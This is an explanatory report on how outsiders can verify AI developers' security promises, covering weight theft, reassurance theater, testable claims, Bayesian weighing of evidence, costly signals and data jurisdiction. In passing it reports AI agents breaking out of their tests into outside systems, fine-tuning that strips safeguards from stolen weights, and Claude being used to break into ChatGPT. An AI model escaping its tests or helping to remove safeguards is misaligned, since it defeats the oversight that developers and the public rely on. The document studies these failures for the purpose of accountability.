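# Checking AI security commitments: which promises outsiders can verify and which only reassure

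## The promises, the people who make them and the people who rely on them

AI security commitments are public statements about how a company or a government protects powerful AI models from theft, tampering and unauthorised use. They are made by developers (the companies that train the models), cloud companies, chip makers and governments. A bank may read such a statement before choosing a supplier, a regulator before deciding whether to write a rule, and a foreign government to judge how safe a rival's AI programme is. Almost none of these readers can inspect the facilities themselves, so they need another way to check whether a promise has been kept.

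### What a thief would take

An AI model is a large network of simple processing units. Each link between two units has a numerical strength, and these numbers are called the model weights. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong, so the weights come to hold what the model has learned. They are stored as files, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. Copying the files leaves the originals in place, so the owner may not notice that a copy was taken.

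A model's weights are worth stealing because they are so expensive to produce. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, write in a passage quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) that in some cases, though not all, someone who acquires the weights can use the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost.

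A thief can also escape the developer's safeguards. Some are separate programs, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and a thief who takes only the weights leaves them behind. Others are behaviors trained into the weights, such as refusing to help with a weapon. These come with the stolen weights, but they are not very hard to remove. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites research in which a fairly small number of extra training examples removed such safeguards and left the model's abilities intact. The thief could then share the unrestricted version.

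Some developers publish their weights on purpose, so theft is not much of a worry for these "open-weight" models. Most of the promises here concern closed-weight models, which customers use over the internet without receiving the files. A competitor can still copy some of a closed model's abilities through distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's outputs. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 US agencies said six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Distillation doesn't require access to the weights, so a developer could keep every promise about its weights and still be copied this way.

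### Who promises what

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a developer as any company that trains leading models from scratch or significantly extends what existing ones can do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are examples. Developers need compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Some own their compute, while others rent it from a cloud provider, which runs data centres for many customers. Chip makers such as Nvidia supply the chips.

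This division of labour matters for promises because each party knows different things. The chip maker knows how the hardware behaves but may not know who is using it. The cloud provider knows where the machines are and who pays for them. The developer knows who on its own staff can access the weights, but may have to take the provider's word about who else can.

Six kinds of promise come up again and again:

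- Who owns the developer. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, would control its for-profit company while holding about 26 percent of it.
- Which country hosts the compute. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion over four years on data centres in the United States, and presented it partly as a contribution to national security.
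- Where the weights sit. In May 2025 Anthropic said that it had begun to limit the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold its weights, which makes it harder to move such large files out unnoticed.
- What software runs. In June 2024 Apple said that its devices would send AI requests only to servers that could prove, by cryptography, that they were running software Apple had published for inspection.
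- Who had access. In a report of August 2026 Anthropic described how a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use its models outside their assigned work. It also said that nobody had taken model weights, as told in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.
- Who audited. In September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of their tests and into outside systems, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving independent evaluators the access an employee has. The evaluators may publish their findings without the companies' editorial control, apart from limited redactions, according to Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*.

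After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that contractors had misused their access. Companies seldom invent admissions like this. Anthropic also said that nobody took the weights, but outsiders have mainly its word for that. According to The Next Web, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the route in had been open for several weeks. None of this suggests that the weights were taken, but the claim that they weren't is only as reliable as the records behind it.

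Promises also differ in how firmly they bind the people who make them. Anthropic publishes security and safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and its Responsible Scaling Policy describes them as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". A customer who quotes one as a guarantee has misread it.

### Security theater and reassurance theater

According to Popik's *Security Theater*, the American security technologist Bruce Schneier introduced the term "security theater" in his 2003 book *Beyond Fear* for measures that provide the feeling of security instead of the reality. *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) gives the example of guards in office lobbies who check visitors' photo IDs. Nobody has explained how having an ID makes a visitor less dangerous, but a uniformed guard checking cards looks like security. Another example is the National Guard troops who stood in US airports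 after the September 2001 attacks with no bullets in their guns.

To call a measure security theater, in Schneier's sense, is to judge that it doesn't work. An outsider can judge a lobby guard by thinking briefly about what the guard does, but usually can't judge AI security this way because the measure and the evidence about it are both inside a company. A more useful term here is reassurance theater, which means a commitment or measure that raises confidence without giving anyone a way to find out whether the risk is lower. Even an excellent measure is reassurance theater if it is meant to reassure customers and regulators but gives them no way to learn whether their confidence is justified.

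Reassurance has some value, as Schneier (2007) argues in *In Praise of Security Theater*. He describes a maternity ward that put electronic bracelets on newborns, with an alarm at the door. The United States had seen about 233 infant abductions in 22 years, with roughly 4 million births a year, so the chance of abduction was about 1 in 375,000. Infant mortality, by the essay's figure, was 1 in 145. The bracelets therefore did little for the babies' safety, but parents were more afraid of abduction than the facts warranted, and a cheap bracelet brought their fear roughly into line with the risk.

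The argument depends on somebody knowing that the real risk is low, and the risk can rise later. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* reports that an audience member at one of Schneier's talks objected that people still feel safe when the situation gets worse, and then underestimate the threat.

Both points matter a great deal for AI. The hospital had 22 years of abduction figures, and a missing baby is hard to overlook. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a low count of known thefts would prove much less. The limited evidence on the most capable attackers is not comforting. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stand at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting weights. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) explains that level 3 should keep out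 criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop a government's hackers. Anthropic fairly objected that RAND had made its assessment without access to the company's internal systems. But Anthropic's own August report had already said that its current safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws.

So the same reassuring statement may leave a small business that worries about ordinary criminals with roughly the right level of concern, but would leave a government that worries about another government less concerned than it should be. Companies are also tempted to offer reassurance instead of improving security, because improving it is expensive. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official quoted in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), lists what better protection would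 take: isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving staff less access to sensitive information. All of these could slow work on new models.

### Working, disclosed, checkable

A security measure may work, the company may have disclosed it, and an outsider may be able to check it. Any one of these can be true without the other two, but people often treat them as the same thing.

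A hypothetical developer keeps its model weights in a single data centre. Its engineers have installed an alarm that cuts the connection when an unusual amount of data starts to leave. The alarm works, but the company has told nobody about it and no outsider could test it. The company does announce that it vets every employee who can access the weights. In practice, a manager signs a form without reading it, and outsiders can't discover this because they never see the forms. The company also has a guard who inspects badges at the front gate. It has never mentioned the guard, but anyone parked across the road can confirm that the inspections happen. These inspections would not stop someone from copying the weights remotely over the network.

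Schneier's essays describe real counterparts to two of these. Schneier argues that the counter-terrorism measures that work are "largely invisible". For example, British police caught a group that planned to blow up airliners with liquid explosives through ordinary detective work, which didn't depend on the target the group had chosen. The sealed medicine bottle is more like the guard at the gate. A shopper can check the seal in a second, but Schneier points out that a poisoner can push a syringe through it.

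In AI, the most common mistake is probably to treat what a company has disclosed as something outsiders can check, because a long, frank document feels like evidence, and to some extent it is. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the 186 pages that Anthropic published in August and is grateful that they revealed alarming things the company had no duty to disclose. Reading them left Mowshowitz moderately more positive about Anthropic, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers have to presume this, because a published document cannot show what the company left out.

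### Who can check, and what they can see

A verifier is anyone other than the promiser who checks a commitment. Verifiers differ a great deal in what they can see.

| Verifier | What they can normally see | What they usually have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The product, the contract, published documents, any certificates the supplier hands over | Nearly everything inside the company and the data centre |
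| Independent researcher | Public products and documents, and any flaws they manage to find | Internal systems and records |
| Auditor | Non-public records, systems and staff, as far as the contract allows | That the company has shown everything relevant |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand, including incident reports in some places | Technical judgements it lacks the staff to make |
| Foreign state | Public statements, satellite pictures of large sites, its own intelligence, anything an agreement opens to it | Most of what happens inside another country's data centres |

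Independent researchers can sometimes find out more than the table suggests by attacking systems. Rao (2026) reports in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that participants in a bug-hunting programme used Claude to break into ChatGPT in September 2026. A successful break-in is strong evidence that a defence failed, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that the defence is sound, because the next attacker may be more skilled or patient.

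Auditors depend heavily on terms that the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. Developers who open their internal records usually do so under one-off contracts, and they can influence the timing, the scope and whether anyone publishes the result. Finding a problem also doesn't give an auditor the power to fix it. In an interview for *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that outside evaluation could become a "checkbox exercise" unless somebody can also make the company fix what the evaluators find.

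### Why companies cannot simply publish everything

Brundage and colleagues argue that companies could and should publish more, but that publication alone is not enough. Many of the details are rightly confidential. An exact description of a company's defenses would help attackers as well as customers, and developers already hold back some of their analysis of how a person might misuse a model to build a weapon. The details also take expertise to understand. Public summaries seldom give the precise conditions of a test, and readers cannot tell from them whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

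The White House has refused to disclose much about its voluntary process for testing advanced models for cyber risks. Nguyen writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that this secrecy makes it hard for developers, Congress and US allies to judge whether the testing is rigorous or fair.

Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) takes a middle course. The company redacted passages from the public version because they could help people misuse its models or were commercially sensitive. It gave the full text to METR, an independent evaluator, and asked METR to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. The public still cannot read the missing passages, but can learn what METR thought of the redactions.

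That is a gain, although outsiders must then trust the reviewer instead of the company. Nguyen notes that AI companies have in many cases paid the organisations that review them, and have hired away their staff with better offers. Reviews also vary in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale for how much confidence an audit can support. They say an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the top step, and as of January 2026 they judged that the top two steps were not yet feasible.

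## Turning a promise into a claim that can be tested

Suppose a developer announces that "our weights are stored securely in the United States". A customer can't check this, because the statement doesn't specify which weights it covers, which attackers the storage should keep out, or whether a copy that an engineer put on a test server in Ireland would break the promise. The first step in judging a promise is therefore to rewrite it so that somebody could, at least in principle, catch the developer breaking it.

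In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) introduced this approach to AI under the name "verifiable claims", meaning statements precise enough to be false, for which people can produce evidence and arguments. They drew on safety engineering, where a nuclear plant's operator, for instance, may have to give the regulator a written argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe. AI developers tend to make claims such as "the cloud services on which our AI systems run are secure". Brundage, Avin and colleagues found that such claims are often too vague for anyone to assess from public information.

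### Rewriting the sentence

A testable version of the promise must specify what it covers, what property it claims, its scope and period, what evidence the promiser offers, who may inspect that evidence, and what observation would show the claim to be false. The table fills in these items for the developer's sentence with invented details, and another developer could reasonably choose different ones.

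| Part of the claim | Original wording | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Thing covered | "Our weights" | Every copy of the weights of three models, including backups, snapshots saved during training, and compressed or retrained versions |
| Property | "Stored securely in the United States" | Every copy is at one of two listed US sites, whether in storage or running on chips. Only 12 listed employees can export one. The defences should stop a well-funded criminal group, and the developer makes no promise about government hackers |
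| Scope | Nothing | All the developer's staff, the cloud provider that runs the sites, and every contractor with access |
| Period | "Are" | 1 January to 30 June 2027, ending early if the developer adds a site or changes provider |
| Evidence | Nothing | A list of all copies, records of every export, the cloud contract, and the results of a break-in attempt by hired testers |
| Who may inspect | Nothing | An outside auditor, who may visit either site at a day's notice and interview staff. The regulator gets the full findings and customers get a summary |
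| What would show it false | Nothing | A copy anywhere else, a copy missing from the list, an export by anyone but the 12, or testers getting a copy out by means that a criminal group could afford |

Even the phrase "our weights" has to be made more specific, because a product name doesn't identify a particular model. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call a security claim "bound" if later readers can work out exactly which system it was about, and "unbound" if they can't. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days. The name didn't change, so researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. Ristea and Mavroudis also collected 69,600 observations of six OpenAI model names over two months, using a configuration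 label that OpenAI supplies. None of the names, including those with a date in them, reliably referred to a single configuration.

A file of weights is easier to identify precisely than a running service. Software auditors identify a file by its hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if the contents change. A developer could give its auditor the hash of each weights file. But a compressed copy has a different hash and might be almost as useful to a thief, so the claim also has to describe the altered copies it covers.

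"Securely" means very little until the developer says which attackers it has in mind. *AI Security Priorities* ranks protecting weights against the most capable adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security, and the RAND-based assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that neither has solved it. A developer that promised security against everyone would probably be wrong. "In the United States" is a separate property, since a copy of the weights can be in the country and still be badly guarded.

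The property must also leave traces that somebody could observe. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led study of how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements, sets aside promises that are only about beliefs or intentions. Promises of this kind, such as "We take security seriously", can help to build norms, but no inspection can confirm them.

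A true statement can most easily mislead through its scope or the period it covers. For example, a promise that covered only employees would exclude the contractors who misused their access to Anthropic's models. Brundage and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that changes to an AI system can make an accurate audit finding misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically if any assumption stops holding.

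Deciding in advance what would count against the claim is probably the most useful part of the exercise. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) sorts objections by what they challenge. In the example, a copy in Dublin would contradict the claim. Learning that an engineer had compiled the list of copies from memory would weaken the evidence without showing the claim to be false. The list could also be accurate but fail to support the claim, if it covered only copies in storage and not those running on chips.

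A precise promise is harder to support because every part of the rewritten claim has to be true at once. Barrett and colleagues examined a small, seven-component piece of a safety argument and found that, if the components are independent, one must be 99.3% sure of each to be 95% sure of the whole. Being 95% sure of each would give only about 70% confidence in the whole. A developer may therefore prefer to promise less and support it better, which is reasonable as long as the narrower promise still covers the risk the customer cares about.

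### Why it is harder to show that something does not exist

The developer in the example claims that copies exist at two sites and nowhere else. An inspector could confirm in an afternoon that the two sites hold copies, but no number of visits to them would settle whether another copy exists elsewhere.

Harack and colleagues describe this as an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but needs a great deal of varied evidence to show that it lacks one. The same problem arises with records, because a promiser can open its whole information system to inspectors and still keep the entries that matter in a secret parallel system. Harack and colleagues also consider it extremely difficult to show credibly that nobody has copied a set of data. This difficulty applies to model weights, since they are data.

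Verifiers usually start from a declaration, such as the developer's list of copies of the model's weights, because it gives them specific items to check and makes any undeclared copy a violation. They then look for omissions, perhaps by comparing the list with network records or talking to former staff. They can also account for scarce resources such as chips. If a developer owns 100,000 chips and can show what 98,000 of them were doing, at most 2,000 were free for undeclared work. This can limit secret training runs, provided the developer has no secret chips. It helps much less with copies of weights, because storage is cheap and easy to buy.

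A negative claim about a boundary is often better than one about the whole world. Harack and colleagues note that data systems are physical, so a promiser can show that a building has no communication channels except those that inspectors have seen. The developer could then claim that no unrecorded transfer of weights has left its two buildings since 1 January, which an auditor has a fair chance of testing. This claim would not rule out a copy that somebody took before that date.

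### Showing enough to convince without exposing secrets

The evidence in the table, especially the list of copies, would help a thief as well as an auditor. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off, which has also hindered arms control. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would reveal how his security apparatus worked and that foreign powers would use this information to attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, partly because effective inspections could expose the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology firms.

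The trade-off is worse when the information is more sensitive, when a check reveals more than the answer to the question, and when the verifier knows less beforehand. If satellite pictures already show where a data centre is, the owner loses little by confirming the address. An inspector can use a tamper-evident seal to check whether anyone has opened a rack of computers without learning what the computers are doing. Harack and colleagues think that most measures of this kind would not reduce the promiser's security.

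Where the evidence is sensitive, the promiser can limit who sees it. Brundage and colleagues suggest in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Harack and colleagues propose a more ambitious arrangement for rival states. Both sides would inspect a data centre in a neutral country, then the promiser would bring in its secret records and the verifier its secret tests. Only the result would leave. The design relies partly on attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running. Harack and colleagues know of no system that fully achieves this, but think existing hardware could come close.

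So a developer has a good reason not to publish its list of copies, but much less reason to refuse to show it to anyone at all.

### How far a piece of evidence should move a reader

Once the claim is precise, the reader has to decide how much the evidence for it is worth. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the reader's odds that the promise is kept, before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the promise is kept, divided by the probability of seeing it if the promise is broken. Multiplying the two gives the odds the reader should hold after seeing the evidence.

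Say a customer starts out 60% confident that the developer keeps its promise, which means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The figures below are illustrative.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the promise is kept | Chance if it is broken | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A press release repeating the promise | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | about 61% |
| A clean audit | 95% | 30% | 3.2 | about 83% |
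| A check that is very hard to cheat | 99% | 2% | 49.5 | about 99% |

For the audit, the customer multiplies 1.5 by 3.17 and gets odds of 4.75, or a probability of about 83%. Even the strictest check leaves some doubt. Speaking to senators about a missile treaty in 1988, US Secretary of State George Shultz said, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but he said the treaty's successive layers of procedures were enough for the purpose.

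All the evidence in the table fits the promise about equally well, at 95% or 99%. A press release and a strict check differ in how often someone breaking the promise could produce the same evidence. People easily forget to ask this, and other fields have had to teach it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto on safety engineering, requires evidence to "discriminate between a claim and alternatives", including the claim's negation. Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles first written for CIA analysts, describes a method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst draws a grid with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then judges each item by its "diagnosticity", meaning how well it helps to tell the explanations apart.

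A reader estimating how likely a promise-breaker is to pass a check should assume that it is trying to pass. Harack and colleagues plan for a "covert adversary", who cheats whenever cheating is likely to go unnoticed. An audit that usually catches careless mistakes may do much worse against a company that had two weeks to move a server. An auditor who checks only a sample of machines will also miss some things by chance.

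With the figures above, a failed audit would lower the customer's confidence from 60% to about 10%. Silence can also lower confidence. If 95% of promise-keepers and 90% of promise-breakers issue a press release, breakers are twice as likely as keepers to issue none (10% against 5%), so confidence in a silent developer falls from 60% to about 43%.

A second piece of evidence is worth less if it repeats the first. Barrett and colleagues say that new evidence adds most when, given what the reader already has, it would be surprising unless the claim were true. Suppose a second auditor also reports no problems. If the second audit is as good as the first and independent of it, confidence rises from 83% to about 94%. If both auditors worked from the same list of copies, a developer who fooled the first would probably fool the second. If the chance of that is 90%, and an honest developer has a 98%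 chance of passing the second audit, confidence rises only to about 84%.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message "cheap talk" when the sender gives up nothing by sending it. In *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) explains that such a message carries no information if the sender always wants the same response, whatever the truth. A developer wants customers to believe that its weights are safe whether they are or not, so honest and dishonest developers would issue the same statement, and the likelihood ratio would be 1. The illustrative press release is slightly more informative because a few promise-breakers might hesitate to lie in public.

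Talk can inform when the speaker and the listener want some of the same things. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject both the view that talk is always worthless and the opposite view. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The buyer has no reason to believe a claim that both are excellent, but can believe the seller about which is better, because the seller gains equally from either sale. In the model, this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and both sides benefit. By the same reasoning, a cloud company that earns as much from either of two services may be believable about which one protects weights better, even if its general claims about security are not.

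CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender loses something if it fails to do as it said. It describes four ways for a company or government to take on such a cost. The sender can make a public commitment that will embarrass it if it backs down. It can spend money at the start that it can't recover, for example on testing facilities. It can accept a cost that continues for years, such as keeping accounts of how its data centres use their chips. Or it can pay up front for something that may later repay the expense, such as AI models that are easier to interpret. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, ran experiments on all four and found that each can make a signal more credible when the cost is high. When the cost was low, only the kind that the sender can later recover had an effect.

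A costly commitment is good evidence only if it costs developers who break their promises more than those who keep them. A developer that secretly kept another copy of its model elsewhere could put up the same $50 million secure building as an honest developer, so the building may barely change the odds that the promise is being kept. A contract that makes the developer pay its customers if an undeclared copy turns up is better evidence, because an honest developer expects to pay nothing under it.

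The promiser must also expect to lose more by breaking the promise than it would gain. Patell and Guest (2026) argue that a public pledge reassures only if that condition holds even for an aggressive government. Otherwise such a government could make the pledge, wait until it had the advantage, and then break it. Their paper, *Demonstrating Restraint*, examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

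A developer that can hide a breach will consider its chance of being caught as well as the penalty. If an undeclared backup saves it $10 million and the chance of discovery is 5%, the penalty must exceed $200 million to make cheating unprofitable. If better inspections raised that chance to 50%, a penalty above $20 million would be enough. A severe penalty without inspections may therefore be weak evidence that the developer will keep its promise.

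Signals also go out of date. Patell and Guest point out that the people in charge can be replaced or change their minds, so a sincere pledge may not predict what happens later. A customer would have reason to reconsider a developer's promise after a change of owner or chief executive.

### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Nobody knows how often a promise-breaking developer passes an audit. The 30% in the table is a guess, and so is the 60% that the customer started from. Barrett and colleagues tried to put numbers on confidence in AI safety claims and found it difficult. They had 50 copies of a language model play different experts and revise their forecasts over several rounds, which made the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily correct. They still recommend the exercise, because working out the numbers forces people to find the weak points in an argument.

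Some conclusions also hold even if the guesses behind them are wrong. If the chance that a promise-breaker issues the press release is anywhere between 85% and 95%, the customer's confidence ends up between 60% and 63%, so the press release is nearly worthless on any plausible figure. The guess matters more for the audit. Confidence rises to about 93% if a promise-breaker passes 10% of the time, but only to about 74% if it passes 50% of the time. A customer who cares about that difference can ask the auditor how a developer with something to hide might have passed.

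Initial confidence matters less as the evidence gets stronger. A sceptic who starts out 30% confident would be 31% confident after the press release, 58% after the audit, and about 95% after the strict check.

A reader who distrusts all of these figures can still ask whether a developer that had broken its promise would have produced the same evidence. A developer hiding a copy in Ireland would leave it off the list, and the list would look just as complete, so the list alone is weak evidence. The developer would find it harder to deceive an auditor who arrived at a day's notice, compared the list with the export records and asked the engineers what they had moved.

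## Claims about ownership and nationality

Companies often try to earn trust by stating their ownership or nationality, for example that they are American, French or no longer Chinese. These claims are harder to fake than most security promises because they rest on company registers, voting rules and laws, which exist outside the company's own computers. But a customer who asks who owns a supplier usually wants to know several things, and the share register shows only one of them.

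### Four questions in one

| Question | Where to look | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the shares? | Company registers, stock-exchange filings, a shareholder list that the contract requires | Owners hidden behind other companies |
| Who can give orders? | The company's charter, voting rights, board appointments, shareholder agreements | Influence through a loan, or a licence the company can't do without |
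| Which government can compel the company? | Laws and court rulings wherever it has a head office, subsidiaries or staff | Secret orders, and laws that nobody enforces |
| Who has working access to the systems? | Access records, staff lists, supplier contracts, inspections | Accounts and connections that are missing from the records |

A company's largest shareholder may not be the one who controls it. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI with about 26 percent of the company, and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares that carry extra votes. S3NS, a French cloud service, runs on Google's technology, but the French defence company Thales controls it. Google has an observer's seat with no vote and no veto, according to sworn testimony in the French National Assembly's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026).

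People can have working access to a company's systems without owning or controlling the company. The contractors who misused Anthropic's models didn't need shares or board seats to do it. A supplier that installs software updates may own no part of the company and still be able to change what its machines do. Access is the hardest of the four to check from outside, because the company making the promise usually owns the records.

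### What a government can demand

The best-known law on this subject, the US CLOUD Act of 2018, grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. US prosecutors had a warrant for the emails, but Microsoft argued that the warrant didn't reach data abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains that Congress changed the law when the Supreme Court was about to settle the question.

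The central provision, the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, applies to companies that provide communication services or "remote computing", which includes much of what cloud companies do. They must comply with valid orders for the contents of communications and for records about a customer if these are in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. To get a warrant for the contents, prosecutors must persuade a judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime, so the Act doesn't let officials search a data centre at will.

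A foreign company can fall under the Act, which covers any provider of the relevant services that is subject to US jurisdiction and has possession, custody or control of the data (Inside Privacy, 2019). *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control'* (2019) points out that the Act never defines those three words, which leaves much room for interpretation. A court may decide that a US parent company controls a file held by its French subsidiary if the parent could order the subsidiary to hand it over. The answer is less clear if the subsidiary's staff and systems are separate enough that it could refuse.

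Other laws have fewer safeguards. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US agencies collect foreigners' data from US cloud providers without a warrant, even from servers abroad, according to *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Richard, 2025), a report for the French Senate's law committee. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens and companies to assist the intelligence services, which may operate inside and outside the country.

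### Microsoft's answer to the French Senate

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to foreign authorities without the French authorities' consent. He replied, "No, I cannot guarantee that", according to the French Senate's *Urgent action required to avoid going off the rails*.

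Carniaux added that it had never happened. heise's *Not sovereign* also reports that Microsoft can refuse a US request only if it is formally unfounded, and that the company wants to tell affected customers but must first ask the US authorities for permission.

Microsoft's admission that it couldn't give a guarantee is stronger evidence than its claim that no transfer had ever taken place. It had nothing to gain from the admission, which competitors could quote. It had an obvious interest in claiming that there had been no transfers, although saying so under oath gives the claim more weight than a press release would have. In May 2026 Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, repeated the claim under oath to the French National Assembly. She said that Microsoft had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to any foreign authority, and that its contracts required it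 to challenge requests in court.

A local executive may not know whether the US government has requested data. At the same hearing, a Google representative said that US rules stop the company from discussing FISA requests. Its public report gives only broad ranges such as 0 to 500, and its French staff know nothing more precise. The report would give that range whether the true number was 0 or 400, so someone could testify honestly that nothing had happened and be wrong. Amazon's representative made a stronger claim, testifying that reports from its cloud business, AWS, include secret requests and show that AWS has never given the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States.

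"Your data stays in France" is a different promise from "no foreign government can obtain your data", and Microsoft's own lawyer would not make the second. This does not mean that US agencies are reading the files of French town halls.

### Whether the CLOUD Act covers model weights

The senators asked about citizens' data. A developer that stores model weights in a Paris data centre has a slightly different problem, because the Act's central provision covers communications and customer records, and weights don't clearly fall into either category.

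A developer that rents its machines from a US cloud company is that company's customer. Prosecutors could argue that the stored weights are information relating to a customer, and a court might agree. That wording fits much less well if the developer keeps the weights on its own machines. Even then, a court could still order a US developer to produce its own property under other laws.

The wording of the CLOUD Act doesn't settle whether it covers model weights, so a company goes too far if it promises that the Act doesn't cover its weights, as does anyone who says that it clearly does. A customer can more usefully ask which companies could hand over a usable copy if a court ordered them to, and where those companies are based.

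### What changes when the customer holds the keys

Encryption can make an order for data much less useful. If a customer encrypts its files before uploading them and keeps the only key, the cloud company can hand over only scrambled data. Amazon's representative told the French National Assembly that a provider can disclose only what it can technically access.

How well encryption protects data depends largely on where the key is kept. Richard reports that ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, doesn't regard encryption as adequate protection against foreign laws, partly because customers usually keep their keys in the cloud too. A promise of "customer-managed keys" may mean only that the customer decides when the provider's systems use them. The claim to test is that neither the provider's staff nor its software could obtain the key, even after an update.

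Encryption protects stored weights better than weights in use. A developer can safely leave an encrypted backup with a provider it doesn't fully trust. But the chips need the weights in readable form to run the model, so whoever controls the machine may be able to copy them. Some hardware is designed to prevent this, but the developer then has to check that it does.

### What ownership rules get right

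Nationality is relevant because governments act through the companies they have power over, and a company whose managers and assets are in one country will find that country's orders very hard to refuse.

Sanctions show most clearly why a provider's nationality matters. Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques* discusses a French judge at the International Criminal Court who lost access to digital and card services after the United States sanctioned the judge. Better encryption or a data centre in Paris would not have prevented this, because US companies have to obey US sanctions wherever their customers live.

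Liability also depends largely on ownership. A US customer can sue a US supplier in a US court and collect damages from its assets. The same judgment may be worth very little against a company with no US assets, so that company has less to lose by breaking its promises.

France has built these points into SecNumCloud, a security certificate for cloud services. Richard describes about 360 rules, some of which concern ownership. The provider must have its head office in the European Union. A single non-European shareholder may hold at most 24 percent of the capital and votes, and all non-European shareholders together may hold at most 39 percent. The certificate also requires that only the provider can work on the systems behind the service, that it strictly controls its employees' access, and that most administration and maintenance takes place in Europe. The ownership caps would be much weaker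 without those access rules. Certified services cost about 25 to 40 percent more than the same providers' ordinary ones.

Even this doesn't remove every kind of dependence. Bleu, a French cloud built on Microsoft technology, was seeking the certificate in 2025. Microsoft owns no shares in Bleu and says it has no operational control over it. The French Senate inquiry still rejected Bleu as a solution, because US suppliers could cut off the technology. Both sides may be right, because Bleu can protect its customers from a US demand for data and still leave them exposed if the updates stop.

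### TikTok: hosting first, then a change of owner

The video app TikTok is the fullest test of these remedies so far, because the United States tried both, first hosting and then a change of ownership. US officials feared that ByteDance, the app's Chinese owner, could give Americans' data to the Chinese authorities or adjust the app's recommendations in those authorities' favour. The Washington Examiner's *White House lifts TikTok ban on government devices after ownership shift* reports that Beijing and TikTok denied this.

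TikTok responded with Project Texas, which began in 2022. It moved US users' data to machines run by Oracle, a US cloud company, and created a US subsidiary to control access. Oracle would also inspect the app's source code. ByteDance remained the owner. Oracle could check where the data was because it ran the machines, but the code was harder to check. In a 2024 court case, the Justice Department said that the code had about 2 billion lines and that Oracle had estimated it would need three years to review them. TikTok's engineers would have kept changing the code during that time.

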